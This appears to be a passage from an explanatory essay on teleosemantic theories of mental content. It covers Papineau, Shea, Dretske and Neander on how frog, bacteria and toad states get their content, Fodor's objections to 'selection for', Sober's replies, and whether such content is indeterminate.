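A desire for food also has a series of effects that selection favoured. It makes Joan reach for the food and swallow it, nutrients enter her blood, and she lives longer. Any of these effects could be the desire's function, and so its content. In response, Papineau adopted Neander's idea of a part's specific function. The heart's specific function, as a component of the circulatory system, is to pump blood. Carrying oxygen to the tissues is a further function, which the heart shares with the lungs, and the heart has still done its job if the lungs fail to supply the oxygen. Papineau argues that, in the same way, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body. The desire has done that even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good.

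This is an advance on Millikan's treatment of infection. The frog's prey-catching system has done its own job once it has caught the fly. If the fly then makes the frog ill, the failure occurred at a later stage, so there is no reason to include the fly's health in what the visual state represents. This result depends on there being one right way to divide a frog into systems.

Papineau used to think that this reasoning could not be applied to frogs. Frogs have no general decision-making system in which beliefs serve desires. One channel guides the snapping, another steers the frog around obstacles, and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. He doubted that creatures like this had states with definite contents, and as late as 2003 he argued that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate. In his 2016 chapter he changed his mind, because he had come to think that a prey-catching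 system can have a specific function without any desires. Papineau now gives a general formula, of which beliefs and desires are a special case:

*Suppose a consumer responds to R with behaviour B, and its specific function is to achieve E. Then R represents C, where C is the condition that will ensure that B leads to E.*

He illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the first call, look up at the second and look down at the third. Looking up is the right thing to do when there is an eagle, so the second call means there is an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes usually set it off.

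The formula defines truth by what has to hold for behaviour to succeed, and critics reply that false beliefs can be useful too. Sometimes this is mere luck, as when a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool halfway there. Papineau says the monkey's desire has achieved its end, but the belief has not done its own job, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

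A belief that is useful *because* it is false is harder to explain away. Papineau considers the possibility, without claiming it is true, that most people overrate their social standing and that selection favoured this because it stops them from losing heart. The belief *I am popular* would then perform a function in unpopular people. He answers that the belief has two functions. One is to keep people's spirits up, which it can do when false. The other is to guide them towards whatever they currently want, and only this one determines its content. If someone enters a popularity contest to win $100, the belief will get her the money only if she is popular. This answer seems right, and it partly solves the problem of conflicting functions, because it implies that a state's content depends on its function as a guide to action.

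### Reaching for something

Millikan and Papineau both allow learning to create functions, but they still look for a consumer that responds to each representation. A brain may not have a separate consumer for each one, because signals can travel along several routes at once or feed back to where they started, and the same activity may contribute to many processes. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) offers a theory that does not need a separate consumer. He calls it varitel semantics because both the source of the functions and the relations between inner states and the world vary.

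Shea starts with what a whole system does. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. For example, a squirrel that raids a bird feeder gets the nuts despite the wind, a thin branch and a collar designed to keep squirrels off. A constantly shaking ball may also reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but this isn't robust in Shea's sense because the ball isn't responding to anything.

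An outcome is *stabilised* if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. There are three ways for this to happen:

- Natural selection favoured systems that produced the outcome.
- The individual learned to produce it through feedback.
- Producing it helped an individual organism to survive, and so to go on producing it.

All three processes apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Its ancestors did better by finding their stores, it has learned from finding food before, and without that food it might have starved. The third process resembles Garson's differential retention, but Shea limits it to organisms, so Boorse's leaking hose and the rock in the stream do not qualify.

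Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a task function. (Intentional design can take the place of stabilisation, though not in an explanation of original content.) He argues that the two features tend to occur together because, as he puts it in a reply to critics, stabilising processes select for robustness, and a good way to achieve robustness is to use inner states that bear useful relations to the world.

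His main case study for this idea is the control of reaching. If a target moves while someone is reaching for it, the hand changes course and still gets there. This happens even when experimenters move the target during a rapid eye movement, so that the person does not notice. A slower process keeps the control system accurate. People who put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss a target by nearly that much, but they learn over a series of trials to hit it again. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, can still correct a reach in progress, but they do not adapt to the goggles. The quick corrections make the outcome robust, and the learning stabilises it.

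To introduce contents, Shea reduces one part of this control system to a device that moves along a line. An inner register *r* varies with the device's position, and another, *t*, is a target value. The device computes δ = *t* − *r*, and δ sets a further register, *a*, which drives the wheels. At first *t* changes at random, so the device keeps heading for different places. When it reaches a power source and recharges, *t* stays at its current value. From then on the device returns to the power source from wherever it is, even if someone pushes it away. Reaching the power source is now a task function, which the device acquired by learning.

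Suppose the power source is at 10, the device is at 4, and the device moves half of δ each second. Then *r* is 4, *t* is 10 and δ is 6, so the device moves 3 units in the first second, to 7. In the next two seconds it reaches 8.5 and then 9.25, and it keeps getting closer to 10. If a fault makes *r* one unit too high, the device will come to rest near 9, without reaching the power source.

| Register | What it represents | Value at position 4, no fault | Value at position 9, with the fault | Correct at 9? |
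|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | Position of the device | 4 | 10 | No |
| *t* | Position of the power source | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| δ | Distance to the power source | 6 | 0 | No |
| *a* | Speed of the device | 3 | 0 | Yes |

When the registers are correct, the subtraction is a sensible way to reach the power source. The errors in *r* and δ explain why the faulty device stops short. Before the first recharge, there would have been no failure to explain, because nothing made 10 a better place to stop than 9.

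### Which relations count?

The relations in this device are correlations. A state carries correlational information about a condition if the condition is more or less probable when the state occurs. Shea calls the correlation exploitable if it holds throughout some region for a single reason. The correlation between a certain green and poison would not be exploitable across both meat and leaves if the two were poisonous for unrelated reasons. Someone who learned that meat of that colour makes people ill, and so avoided the leaves, would be right only by accident. An exploitable correlation need not be strong. A faint sign of a predator may be worth acting on, because ignoring a real predator can be fatal.

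Every state correlates with many things, so Shea needs a way to choose which of them it represents. The register *r* correlates with both the device's position and the activity in its sensor. But the sensor's activity helps to explain how the device reaches the power source only because it correlates with position, so its part in the explanation is *mediated* by that further correlation. According to Shea, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. This rule determines what every inner register represents, as Millikan's rule did for a signal between two animals, but it does not require identifying which part is the consumer.

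Besides correlation, a system can use a *structural correspondence*, in which relations among inner states mirror relations among things in the world. A road map is useful for a similar reason. The distances between its dots match the distances between towns, so someone can plan a route without visiting any of them. Shea's leading example is the map of space in a rat's hippocampus. Cells there fire when the rat is in particular places, and the tendency of some cells to activate one another mirrors how close those places are. A correspondence helps to determine content only if the system uses it, since with enough ingenuity one can find some relation among a rat's cells that mirrors almost anything.

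Shea can give more specific functions than Millikan and Papineau can to behaviour that an animal has just learned, and the contents he assigns fit the way neuroscientists look for quantities that brain activity tracks. He also accepts that functions can conflict. Some male spiders approach a mate who will eat them. The states that guide this approach get their content from how such behaviour contributed to reproduction, while those that regulate the spider's body can get theirs from keeping it alive. This works when different states serve the different functions, but it is less clear what a single state would represent if it served two functions that required different conditions.

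Frances Egan argues that Shea's account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, an objection Shea has tried to answer. What makes one explanation more direct than another might depend partly on what the person asking wants to know. Shea means causal explanation, which leaves less room for such interests than a search for whatever contents make the best sense of behaviour. But the frog's diseased flies are a difficulty for him too, because the correlation of the frog's state with healthy food seems to explain how snapping kept frogs alive at least as directly as its correlation with food does.

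## Can a state's content come from what it is meant to respond to?

Diseased flies are a problem for theories that base content on how an animal benefits from its states. An alternative is to start with what produces the state. Perhaps the frog's state represents whatever the frog's visual system has the function of detecting. Dretske developed a theory of this kind in the 1980s, and Neander later gave it a different foundation.

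### Indication

Smoke means fire, and the number of rings in a tree stump means the age of the tree when it died. Dretske called this relation indication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his definition, an event of type R indicates that a condition C obtains if and only if

(i) C does obtain, and

(ii) the probability of C, given R, is 1, provided that certain background conditions hold.

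For a car's fuel gauge, the background conditions (Dretske's "channel conditions") would include sound wiring. Clause (i) rules out false indication. If a short circuit moves the needle to "full" when the tank is empty, the needle does not indicate a full tank at all. Indication therefore cannot be the same as representation, since representations can be false.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for misrepresentation, since a state that is supposed to indicate a cat might occur when there is only a fox.

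Clause (ii) is very strict. Suppose again that food is in front of the frog in 70 per cent of the cases where its state occurs. The probability of food is then 0.7, so the state does not indicate food even when a fly is there. If the same was true of ancestral frogs, selection cannot have favoured their states for indicating food. Dretske could count only surroundings in which everything small, dark and moving is food, but he would need a reason for that choice that does not assume the state is about food.

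### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske saw a different problem, which he illustrated with bacteria that live in the sea and do badly in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, it can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but whether it is one depends on what the magnetosomes are supposed to indicate:

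| What the state might represent | At home in the north | Near a misleading bar magnet | Moved to the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-poor sediment this way | True | False | False |
| The Earth's magnetic north this way | True | False | True |
| Local magnetic north this way | True | True | True |

On the last reading, the bar magnet doesn't make the bacteria err. It merely changes the local field, and they represent the change correctly.

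The selected effects theory does not obviously favour one row over the other. The bacteria reached the sediment by following the local field, so selection favoured both effects, and neither is a mere by-product like the zebras' dark hooves.

The same difficulty arises for people, so denying that bacteria represent anything would not avoid it. When Joan sees a chair across the room, light from the chair reaches her eyes and changes her retinas before she enters any state that might be about a chair. If that state indicates the chair, it does so by indicating something about the light. Yet Joan walks over and sits on the chair, so her state must represent the chair and not the light. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because it concerns how states can represent distal (distant) things rather than their proximal (nearer) effects.

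Having more than one sense does not solve the problem, because if the bacteria could also detect the sediment by its darkness, their state might represent *local magnetic north or reduced light*.

### Learning as a cure

Dretske's solution was to require learning. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson explains it with a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. The rat can also learn new signs of snakes, such as a smell, which adds to the list of things that trigger its snake state. Another rat may learn a different list, but the snake stays the same. Dretske concluded that the state's function is to indicate the snake, because it has no fixed list of nearer causes to indicate.

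Garson defends a slightly different version, in which the list is not the content even at a single moment, because the rat's brain has the function of responding to whichever signs learning picks up. But "a sign that this rat has learned to use" also describes the nearer causes, and it fits every rat at every age, so something more is needed to exclude it. One could add that selection favoured this kind of learning because it helped rats detect snakes, but a similar argument would imply that the bacteria have states about sediment without any learning. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible.

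The requirement also seems to exclude too much. Frogs and newborn babies probably have some perceptual systems that work without learning new signs. If Dretske was right in 1986, the states those systems produce cannot misrepresent anything. By 1988 he seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. He then had no account of how innate perception could be about distant things.

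Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. One mismatch is that, if functions are selected effects, a state's correlation with sediment can't be its function, because the correlation isn't one of the state's effects.

### Neander's two clauses

Neander's theory starts from the fact that perceptual systems respond to things. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Suppose that red things caused ancestral visual systems to go into a state RED, and that selection favoured those systems partly for this reason. Then present-day visual systems have the function of responding to red by producing RED, and RED represents red. In *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander limits the theory to sensory perception.

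So far this does not solve the distality problem, since red surfaces affect the eye only through light. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Neander's admission that if selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. She therefore adds a second clause. Let R be a state that a perceptual system S produces, let C be a possible content, and let Prox-C be a nearer cause that lies between C and R. Then R represents that C is present, and not that Prox-C is present, if

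1. *selection favoured S for responding to Cs by producing Rs, and*
2. *if selection favoured S for responding in this way to Prox-Cs as well, it did so because responding to Prox-Cs was a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.*

In the frog, a small dark object changes the pattern of light, the light changes the retina, and the retina triggers the state. Selection favoured responding to the light and to the retina's activity because frogs thereby responded to the object. The explanation doesn't work in reverse, since neither the light nor the retinal activity did frogs any good by itself. The state therefore represents the object.

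For the bacteria, the two clauses pick out the Earth's magnetism, the middle row of the table. Sediment fails the first clause because it does not turn the magnets. The local field passes the first clause but fails the second, because following it was a means of following the Earth's magnetism. If bacteria had perception, the bar magnet would cause an error about the Earth's magnetic north, and a move to the southern hemisphere would kill them without causing any error.

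### What counts as a mistake for a frog

The first clause also determines which property of the object the frog represents. Neander offers a test for whether an event has an effect because of one property, D, rather than another, Q. The test requires that the effect would still have occurred if the event had been D but not Q, and would not have occurred if the event had been Q but not D.

Her main evidence comes from toads, which have a group of brain cells called T5(2) that usually trigger prey-catching. These cells fire when a worm crawls past or when a worm-shaped piece of cardboard moves in the direction of its length, but not in response to food that lacks this shape and motion. The cells therefore respond to the worm because it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, not because it is food.

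The frog's visual system responds to whether things are small, dark and moving, but not to whether they are nutritious. By the same reasoning, selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Selection favoured responding to small, dark, moving things because they were nutritious, but it does not follow that the frog's state represents nutrition. On Neander's theory the state means *small, dark, moving thing here*, whereas on Millikan's it means *food here*. The diseased flies are no longer a problem, because ancestral frogs could not see disease either. Neander's theory also implies that Pietroski's kimu represent red, as he thought they should.

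This reading implies that a frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the state is accurate, even though the frog gets no meal. Misrepresentation is still possible, although some early writers thought this reading ruled it out. The state would be false if something large and looming caused it. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, do try to catch unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs. In people, RED would be false when a grey patch looks reddish because of the colours around it.

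It is hard to decide by intuition whether the frog's response to the pellet is an error, so Neander appeals to the science of vision. According to mainstream theories, visual systems represent the surface features of objects before they represent anything deeper, such as whether something is good to eat. A theory on which the frog's state represents only food leaves out this first stage. This is a good reason to prefer her reading for the early stages of vision, but a later state in the frog may still represent food.

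Neander's theory does not extend easily to thought because, as Millikan points out, no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Perception also raises a problem, since an animal may see a shade that none of its ancestors saw. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her book, describes her answer, which uses second-order similarity, a notion much like Shea's structural correspondence. An animal could then represent a new shade by its place between familiar ones. Hundertmark (2019), in *Explaining how to perceive the new*, argues that this proposal does not work.

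### Is the second clause consistent with the first?

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether Neander's second clause fits her basic idea. The first clause favours whatever the system is causally sensitive to, while the second favours whatever that sensitivity was good for. If responding to light was only a means of responding to the object, then responding to the object was arguably only a means of getting food, and the second clause would lead to Millikan's reading.

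Neander can answer that the second clause never applies to food, because the frog's visual system does not respond to nutrition. But a critic might ask why the system counts as responding to the object. The same light without the object, as in a perfect film of a fly, would produce the state, and a fly in complete darkness would not. This resembles the test that excluded food, but that test compares two properties of one event, whereas the fly's movement and the light's arrival are two events in a chain. An earlier event can be a cause even if a later one would have been enough to produce the effect. The two clauses therefore seem consistent. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, accepts that they are but thinks they give the wrong contents.

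Schulte's counterexample is an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so selection favours toads that snap at these insects only when they are red. Unlike the food value of an ordinary fly, the potassium causes the colour that the toad sees. The toad's visual system therefore responds to potassium by means of responding to red. Neander's two clauses then imply that the toad's state represents *potassium-rich thing here*, but being rich in potassium is the kind of hidden property she wanted to keep out of perception. Schulte thinks a similar problem may arise in real cases, such as smell.

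### Do constancies help?

Schulte keeps Neander's first clause and replaces the second with three conditions. The most important is that a perceptual constancy mechanism produces the state. Such mechanisms keep a perceptual state the same when an object stays the same but its effect on the senses changes. White paper, for example, looks white both outdoors and in a dim room.

Toads have size constancy. Their T5(2) cells respond to an object 1 cm high whether its image on the retina spans 2 degrees or 32. These angles correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. Since no single image size is present every time the cells respond correctly, Schulte concludes that only the object itself can be the normal cause of their response, meaning the kind of cause that selection favoured them for responding to.

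Someone could still say that the cells represent *an image of 2 degrees, or of 3 degrees,* and so on. Schulte therefore adds a second condition, that a state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. His third condition is that when two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one. Redness is a more immediate cause than potassium, so the toad represents red.

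Garson has three objections. He thinks the argument from constancy is really Dretske's, and that it works for any mechanism that turns many sensory inputs into one state. A rat that can see, hear or feel a rattlesnake has such a mechanism, although constancies normally operate within a single sense. He also finds the naturalness condition ad hoc, because it just forbids the disjunctive contents that cause trouble. Finally, he denies that the potassium case is about distality. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the dispute is over which property it represents the insect as having.

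The last point is a useful distinction, but Neander's theory still yields a content she rejects. Garson would combine her first clause with Dretske's learning requirement, which brings back the problem of innate perception. Schulte (2022) answers the criticisms in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* and also argues against Garson's alternative.

Balthazar's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns how constancies work. He describes a simple visual system that treats the brightest region of the incoming light as coming from a white surface and judges other surfaces by comparison. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is middle grey and reflects half.

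| Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | How A looks | How B looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | White | Middle grey |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | White | Middle grey |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | Light grey | White |

The light from A falls by half between the first two rows, but A still looks white, so the system has colour constancy. In the third row, uneven lighting produces an illusion. But whenever the system correctly sees a surface as white, the light from that surface is also the brightest it receives. This nearer cause is present just as reliably as the white surface, so constancy alone does not rule it out as the state's content. If the state represents *brightest region of light*, the third row contains no error.

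The immediacy condition adds to the problem, because the brightest region is closer to the eye. Schulte must therefore say that being white is more natural than being the brightest. Balthazar answers that surface colours are relational too, because a surface absorbs light according to the *differences* between the energy levels its electrons can occupy.

Real visual systems are much more complicated, but many models of colour constancy similarly extract a stable feature from varying light. This seems to me a serious problem for any attempt to identify the distant object only by looking for a constant cause. Neander's means-to-an-end clause does better because it can explain why the surface matters more than the light, but the same clause also allowed potassium to count as content.

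### Cues that distance does not cause

The theory faces another difficulty if perception can represent things that do not cause the perceptual state. E. J. Green argues that Neander's causal requirement misdescribes the perception of movement. When Joan sees a ball roll past, her visual state seems to represent one thing moving from place to place. Green argues that, on Neander's account, it represents only that something is in one place, then that something is in the next.

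Todd Ganson objects that visual systems sometimes estimate distance from cues that correlate with it but do not causally depend on it. A possible example is the shape of the edge between two regions of a scene. The region that bulges outwards at the edge often belongs to the nearer object, but being near does not make an object bulge. If the visual system relies on this cue, the object's distance does not cause the resulting state, so by Neander's first clause the state cannot represent distance, even though estimating distance seems to be what the state is for.

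Ganson (2021), in *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception*, proposes that successful perception requires a genuine correlation with the thing perceived, but not necessarily a causal link from it. Two things can correlate reliably because they have a common cause, like the arrivals of one radio signal at two places. Neander could adopt this weaker requirement to account for distance, but she would then need a new argument for excluding food from the content of the frog's visual state. Her existing argument is that the frog's visual system is not causally sensitive to nutrition. That would no longer be enough, because a fly's appearance and its food value both result from how flies develop and so correlate through a common cause.

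## Does a history of selection settle on one content?

In a frog's pond, most things that look like flies are also good to eat. Neander and Millikan both appeal to what selection favoured in ancestral frogs, but on Neander's theory the frog's state means *small, dark, moving thing here*, and on Millikan's it means *frog food here*. If one history supports both readings, it may favour neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways a history could fail to settle the content, apart from the problem about distant and nearer causes.

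### Properties that never come apart, and chains of effects

Fodor raised one difficulty in 1990 with an imaginary pond where all the flies, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. A frog that catches 100 flies there also catches 100 small, dark, moving things, and it is equally well fed under either description. We can say either that its detector's function is to detect flies or that it is to detect small, dark, moving things. If the content of the frog's state depends on which description we prefer, the theory has not explained content in natural terms.

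Neander's difficulty does not require any properties to go together. She imagines antelopes in which selection favours an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form has a series of effects:

1. The blood takes up more oxygen.
2. The antelopes can therefore move to higher ground.
3. There they find richer pasture in summer.
4. Better food makes them healthier, harder to catch and more attractive to mates.
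5. They survive and reproduce more often.

Each of these effects helped to bring about the next, and selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of them, so none is a by-product like a heart's thump. The selected effects theory therefore seems to make the whole series the haemoglobin's function. The frog's detector has a similar series. It responds to small, dark, moving things. This helps the frog to catch them, which feeds the frog and so helps it to survive and reproduce. A theory of content has to specify which part of this series determines what the detector represents.

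Fodor's difficulty partly turns into Neander's once we ask what each property did. If someone had bleached the flies in the imaginary pond but left them nutritious, the frogs' detectors would not have responded. If someone had removed the nutrients but left the flies looking the same, the frogs would have snapped and gone hungry. So even where the two properties always occur together, the flies' appearance triggered the state and their nutrients made the snap worthwhile. But this doesn't tell us which property the state is about.

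One could say that a part's specific function is the most immediate thing it contributes. For haemoglobin, that is oxygen uptake, which seems right. The test is less decisive for the frog, because the answer depends on which part we start with. The visual system's most immediate job is to respond to small, dark, moving things, while the prey-catching system's job is to get food.

### Four readings of one frog

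Two other philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between appearance and food. Nicholas Agar suggested in 1993 that the state means *small, dark, moving frog food here*, so its content includes every property causally responsible for the selection. Manolo Martínez proposed in 2013 that the content is instead the natural kind that explains why those properties so often occur together. He has in mind a homeostatic property cluster, a kind whose members share many features because some underlying cause keeps those features together. Flies are small, dark and nutritious because of how they develop, so on this view the state means roughly *fly here*.

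The readings differ on which snaps involve a mistake. All the objects listed in the table are moving, and the last one triggers the frog's state only because of a fault in the frog's nervous system.

| What the state means | Lead pellet | Small, dark, edible beetle | Large, pale, edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small, dark, moving thing* (Neander) | Accurate | Accurate | Error |
| *Frog food* (Millikan) | Error | Accurate | Accurate |
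| *Small, dark, moving frog food* (Agar) | Error | Accurate | Error |
| *Fly* (Martínez) | Error | Error | Error |

Agar's reading has the advantage of including everything that mattered to selection, but it is hard to see where the list should end. A fly's freedom from disease also helped make the snap worthwhile, so his principle may lead back to the overly specific contents that caused trouble for Millikan. Martínez's proposal avoids such lists, but frogs eat many kinds of insects and worms, and no one kind is likely to account for all of their meals. If the kind is as broad as *small animal*, the beetle is no longer an error, and the reading comes close to Millikan's. Artiga has since combined Martínez's approach with Millikan's theory and extended it to representations that do not refer to natural kinds.

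All these proposals take for granted that there is a fact about which properties selection favoured a trait for. Fodor came to doubt that.

### A mind or a law

Fodor's *Against Darwinism* (2008) begins with a logical difference between "select" and "select for". If something selects elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then it selects animals that live in Africa. But selection *for* big ears is not selection for living in Africa, even if all and only the big-eared animals live there. Philosophers call "selection for" *intensional* (with an s), meaning that replacing one description with another that applies to exactly the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. "Joan believes that" is also intensional, since she can believe there is a cat in the garden without believing that the neighbour's pet is there, even if the cat is the neighbour's pet.

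His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain why traits are common, the theory of natural selection needs the distinction between a trait that selection favoured and one that merely came along with it.
2. If two traits always occur together, the distinction depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent that does the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
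4. Natural selection is not an agent and has no intentions.
5. There are no laws about which traits win.
6. The theory therefore cannot explain why traits are common.

Fodor illustrates the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The zinnias that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and not for roots because of what she has in mind. She would have kept short-rooted zinnias if those had sold better. No such intentions guided the selection of frogs, because the Mother Nature who some writers say "wanted" them to catch flies doesn't exist.

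Fodor rejects laws of selection because a trait's success depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal against a green background, unless it also prevents mates from finding it. Being big helps against some predators but makes it harder to run from others. A trait's value also depends on the rest of the animal, because whole animals compete, not separate traits. Fodor thinks all laws outside basic physics have exceptions, so exceptions alone would not rule out laws of selection. But he also thinks that behind each law there is a real regularity, which interference sometimes hides. He sees no such regularity favouring small animals over large ones, or large over small, since the world contains a great many of both.

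Fodor does allow that explanations of how particular traits evolved can be good ones. He compares them to the explanation that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for cavalry. That may be true without there being any law that connects mud with the outcomes of battles, and it does nothing to explain why Nelson won at Trafalgar. But Fodor holds that historical narratives of this sort do not support claims about what would have happened otherwise. He therefore concludes that there is very likely no such thing as selection for a trait. (He does not doubt that evolution occurred, or that people and chimpanzees have common ancestors.)

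This would undermine teleosemantics, because if selection never favours anything *for* one property and not another, the frog's visual system has no selected function that could determine what its states are about.

### Is causation enough?

Sober answers that "selection for", as he defines it, is a causal notion, so it requires no agent. In his 2008 reply, he adds that the expression is intensional because it specifies which property caused an effect. Ordinary causal explanations are intensional in the same way. If a bridge collapsed because a lorry was too heavy, it did not collapse because the lorry was green, even if every lorry of that weight is green. Since this explanation is intensional but involves no mind, it also weakens Fodor's complaint that a theory of content based on "selection for" explains intentionality by something already intentional.

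Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar point in their review of the book that Fodor later wrote with Piattelli-Palmarini. If dark colour helps moths to reproduce and another trait merely accompanies it, only the colour causes the moths' success, and biologists need no further mechanism to separate the two. Godfrey-Smith agreed in *It Got Eaten*, in the London Review of Books. A blog post, *At last, a proper review of Fodor and Piatelli-Palmerini* (2010), highlights his diagnosis that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini treat selection as an agent, which they criticise others for doing. Asking how selection could "tell" a useful trait from its companion assumes that something looks at both.

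In replies written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it "preposterous" to deny that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. They accept that scientists can discover such facts by experiment, and that polar bears are white partly because whiteness hid earlier bears in the snow. But they deny that the *theory* of natural selection explains the difference, because they think selection can respond only to correlations between traits and success, and linked traits are equally correlated with success.

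Whatever this implies for biology, the concession gives teleosemantics most of what it needs. The account of function requires a fact about which effects of earlier items caused those items to spread, but not a single theory that covers every such fact.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected to the causal definition in a letter to the London Review of Books. They argued that if "selected for" just means "causes reproductive success", then explaining a trait by saying that selection favoured it is like explaining that John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. But the cause and the thing to be explained are different. In the zebra example, what the stripes did for a few early zebras explains why half the population had stripes 95 generations later. The stripes could have helped those few and still died out by chance, or spread by chance without helping, so defining "selected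 for" this way doesn't make the explanation empty.

### What the laws would have to cover

Sober also disputes the claim that there are no laws. Fodor considers generalisations such as "small animals do better than large ones", which leave out the environment. Sober thinks the obvious remedy is to include it, and he cites Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. In a simplified version, mating is random, every offspring has one mother and one father, and rearing a son takes as many resources as rearing a daughter. If males outnumber females in such a population, there will be selection for producing daughters.

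Suppose there are 60 males and 40 females, who together produce 120 offspring. Each male has two offspring on average and each female has three. A parent who produced ten sons can expect 20 grandchildren, and a parent who produced ten daughters can expect 30. The advantage of producing the rarer sex disappears when the sexes are equally common. This generalisation is not about any particular species or place, and we can use it to work out what would happen in populations that have never existed.

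Sober thinks that a carefully stated version of Fisher's model is a mathematical truth. Some philosophers would refuse to call it a law for that reason, but this does not help Fodor, because laws matter to his argument only as support for claims about what would have happened. Either mathematical truths can be laws, in which case there are laws of selection, or something other than a law can support those claims.

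Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that a real theory of adaptation would have to specify what all adaptations have in common. They compare laws of selection unfavourably with the law of gravity, which involves only masses and distances. Laws of selection would have to allow for every kind of creature and environment, and Central Park alone, they report, has more than ten thousand species. Fodor had earlier compared adaptation to getting rich. Genghis Khan, Andrew Carnegie and Carnegie's heirs all got rich, but in such different ways that there could hardly be one theory of how to do it.

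Sober grants that there is little to say about what all cases of selection share, but he denies that a theory of selection needs such an account. Physics has separate laws for the sources of gravitational and electrical forces, and common laws for what forces do once they are present. Similarly, biologists have separate models of how selection arises for sex ratios, foraging and cooperation, and common principles for how selection then changes a population. This convincingly answers the demand for one universal law. But it doesn't follow that a model of this kind covers the frog, and a defender of teleosemantics should not have to wait for one.

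It seems better to deny that every causal fact about selection needs a law *of selection*. Philosophers disagree about whether one particular event can cause another without any law. Sober takes no side because he finds neither case convincing. Donald Davidson held that there must be a law, but that it need not use the same terms as the causal claim. Even on his view, laws about light and nerve cells could explain why bleached flies would not have triggered the frog's state, and laws about digestion could explain why flies without nutrients would not have fed the frog, without either set of laws mentioning adaptation. Fodor himself accepts that some laws govern what happens when two creatures compete, though he doubts that they are laws about competition.

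He makes a similar concession about Sober's toy when he says that the structure of the device settles what would have happened to balls of other colours. If so, intentions and laws of selection are not the only things that can settle such questions. Sober asks why the structure of frogs and their surroundings could not do so in nature.

Facts about particular populations can therefore distinguish a cause of success from something that merely accompanied it, a task for which Fodor wanted general laws. But these facts may not single out one cause. Fodor asks whether early mammals outlasted the dinosaurs because they were small or because they could tolerate a wider range of temperatures. If small size was one reason for the tolerance, both answers may be right, and the two traits belong to one chain of causes. Causal facts include what each link in such a chain did, but they don't determine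 which link is the content.

### Living with indeterminacy

Some defenders of teleosemantics think the frog's state need not have one determinate content. Dennett maintained in 1995 that indeterminacy in such cases is harmless. Papineau, in his earlier work, accepted it for creatures without beliefs and desires, though he later changed his mind. Bergman gave a fuller defence in 2021, arguing that the frog's indeterminacy is more like vagueness than like the radical kinds of indeterminacy that some philosophers find in language. He also thinks there are good reasons not to expect it in human beliefs and desires.

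All four readings agree that the frog's state is accurate when an ordinary fly sets it off, and that it is an error when an experimenter's hand sets it off in a frog with brain damage. They disagree only about things such as pellets. Similarly, "bald" is vague because some men are definitely bald and others definitely are not, but there may be no fact about whether the men in between are bald. A state with somewhat indeterminate content could therefore still misrepresent, and so meet the requirement that the crude causal theory failed.

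The comparison is imperfect because a man on the border of baldness has a middling amount of hair, whereas a lead pellet is not a borderline case of anything in the table. It is definitely small and dark, and definitely not food. It is unsettled which of two quite different standards applies to it. This looks more like a word with two meanings than a vague word, and a critic could reasonably call this a more serious kind of indeterminacy.

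Bergman suggests that his view also explains why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long. That is some evidence for it, but there are other explanations. For example, Neander and Millikan could both be right if the frog has an early visual state that represents the look of a thing and a later one that represents food. Neither state would then be indeterminate. This explanation would not work for a simpler creature in which a single state has both roles.

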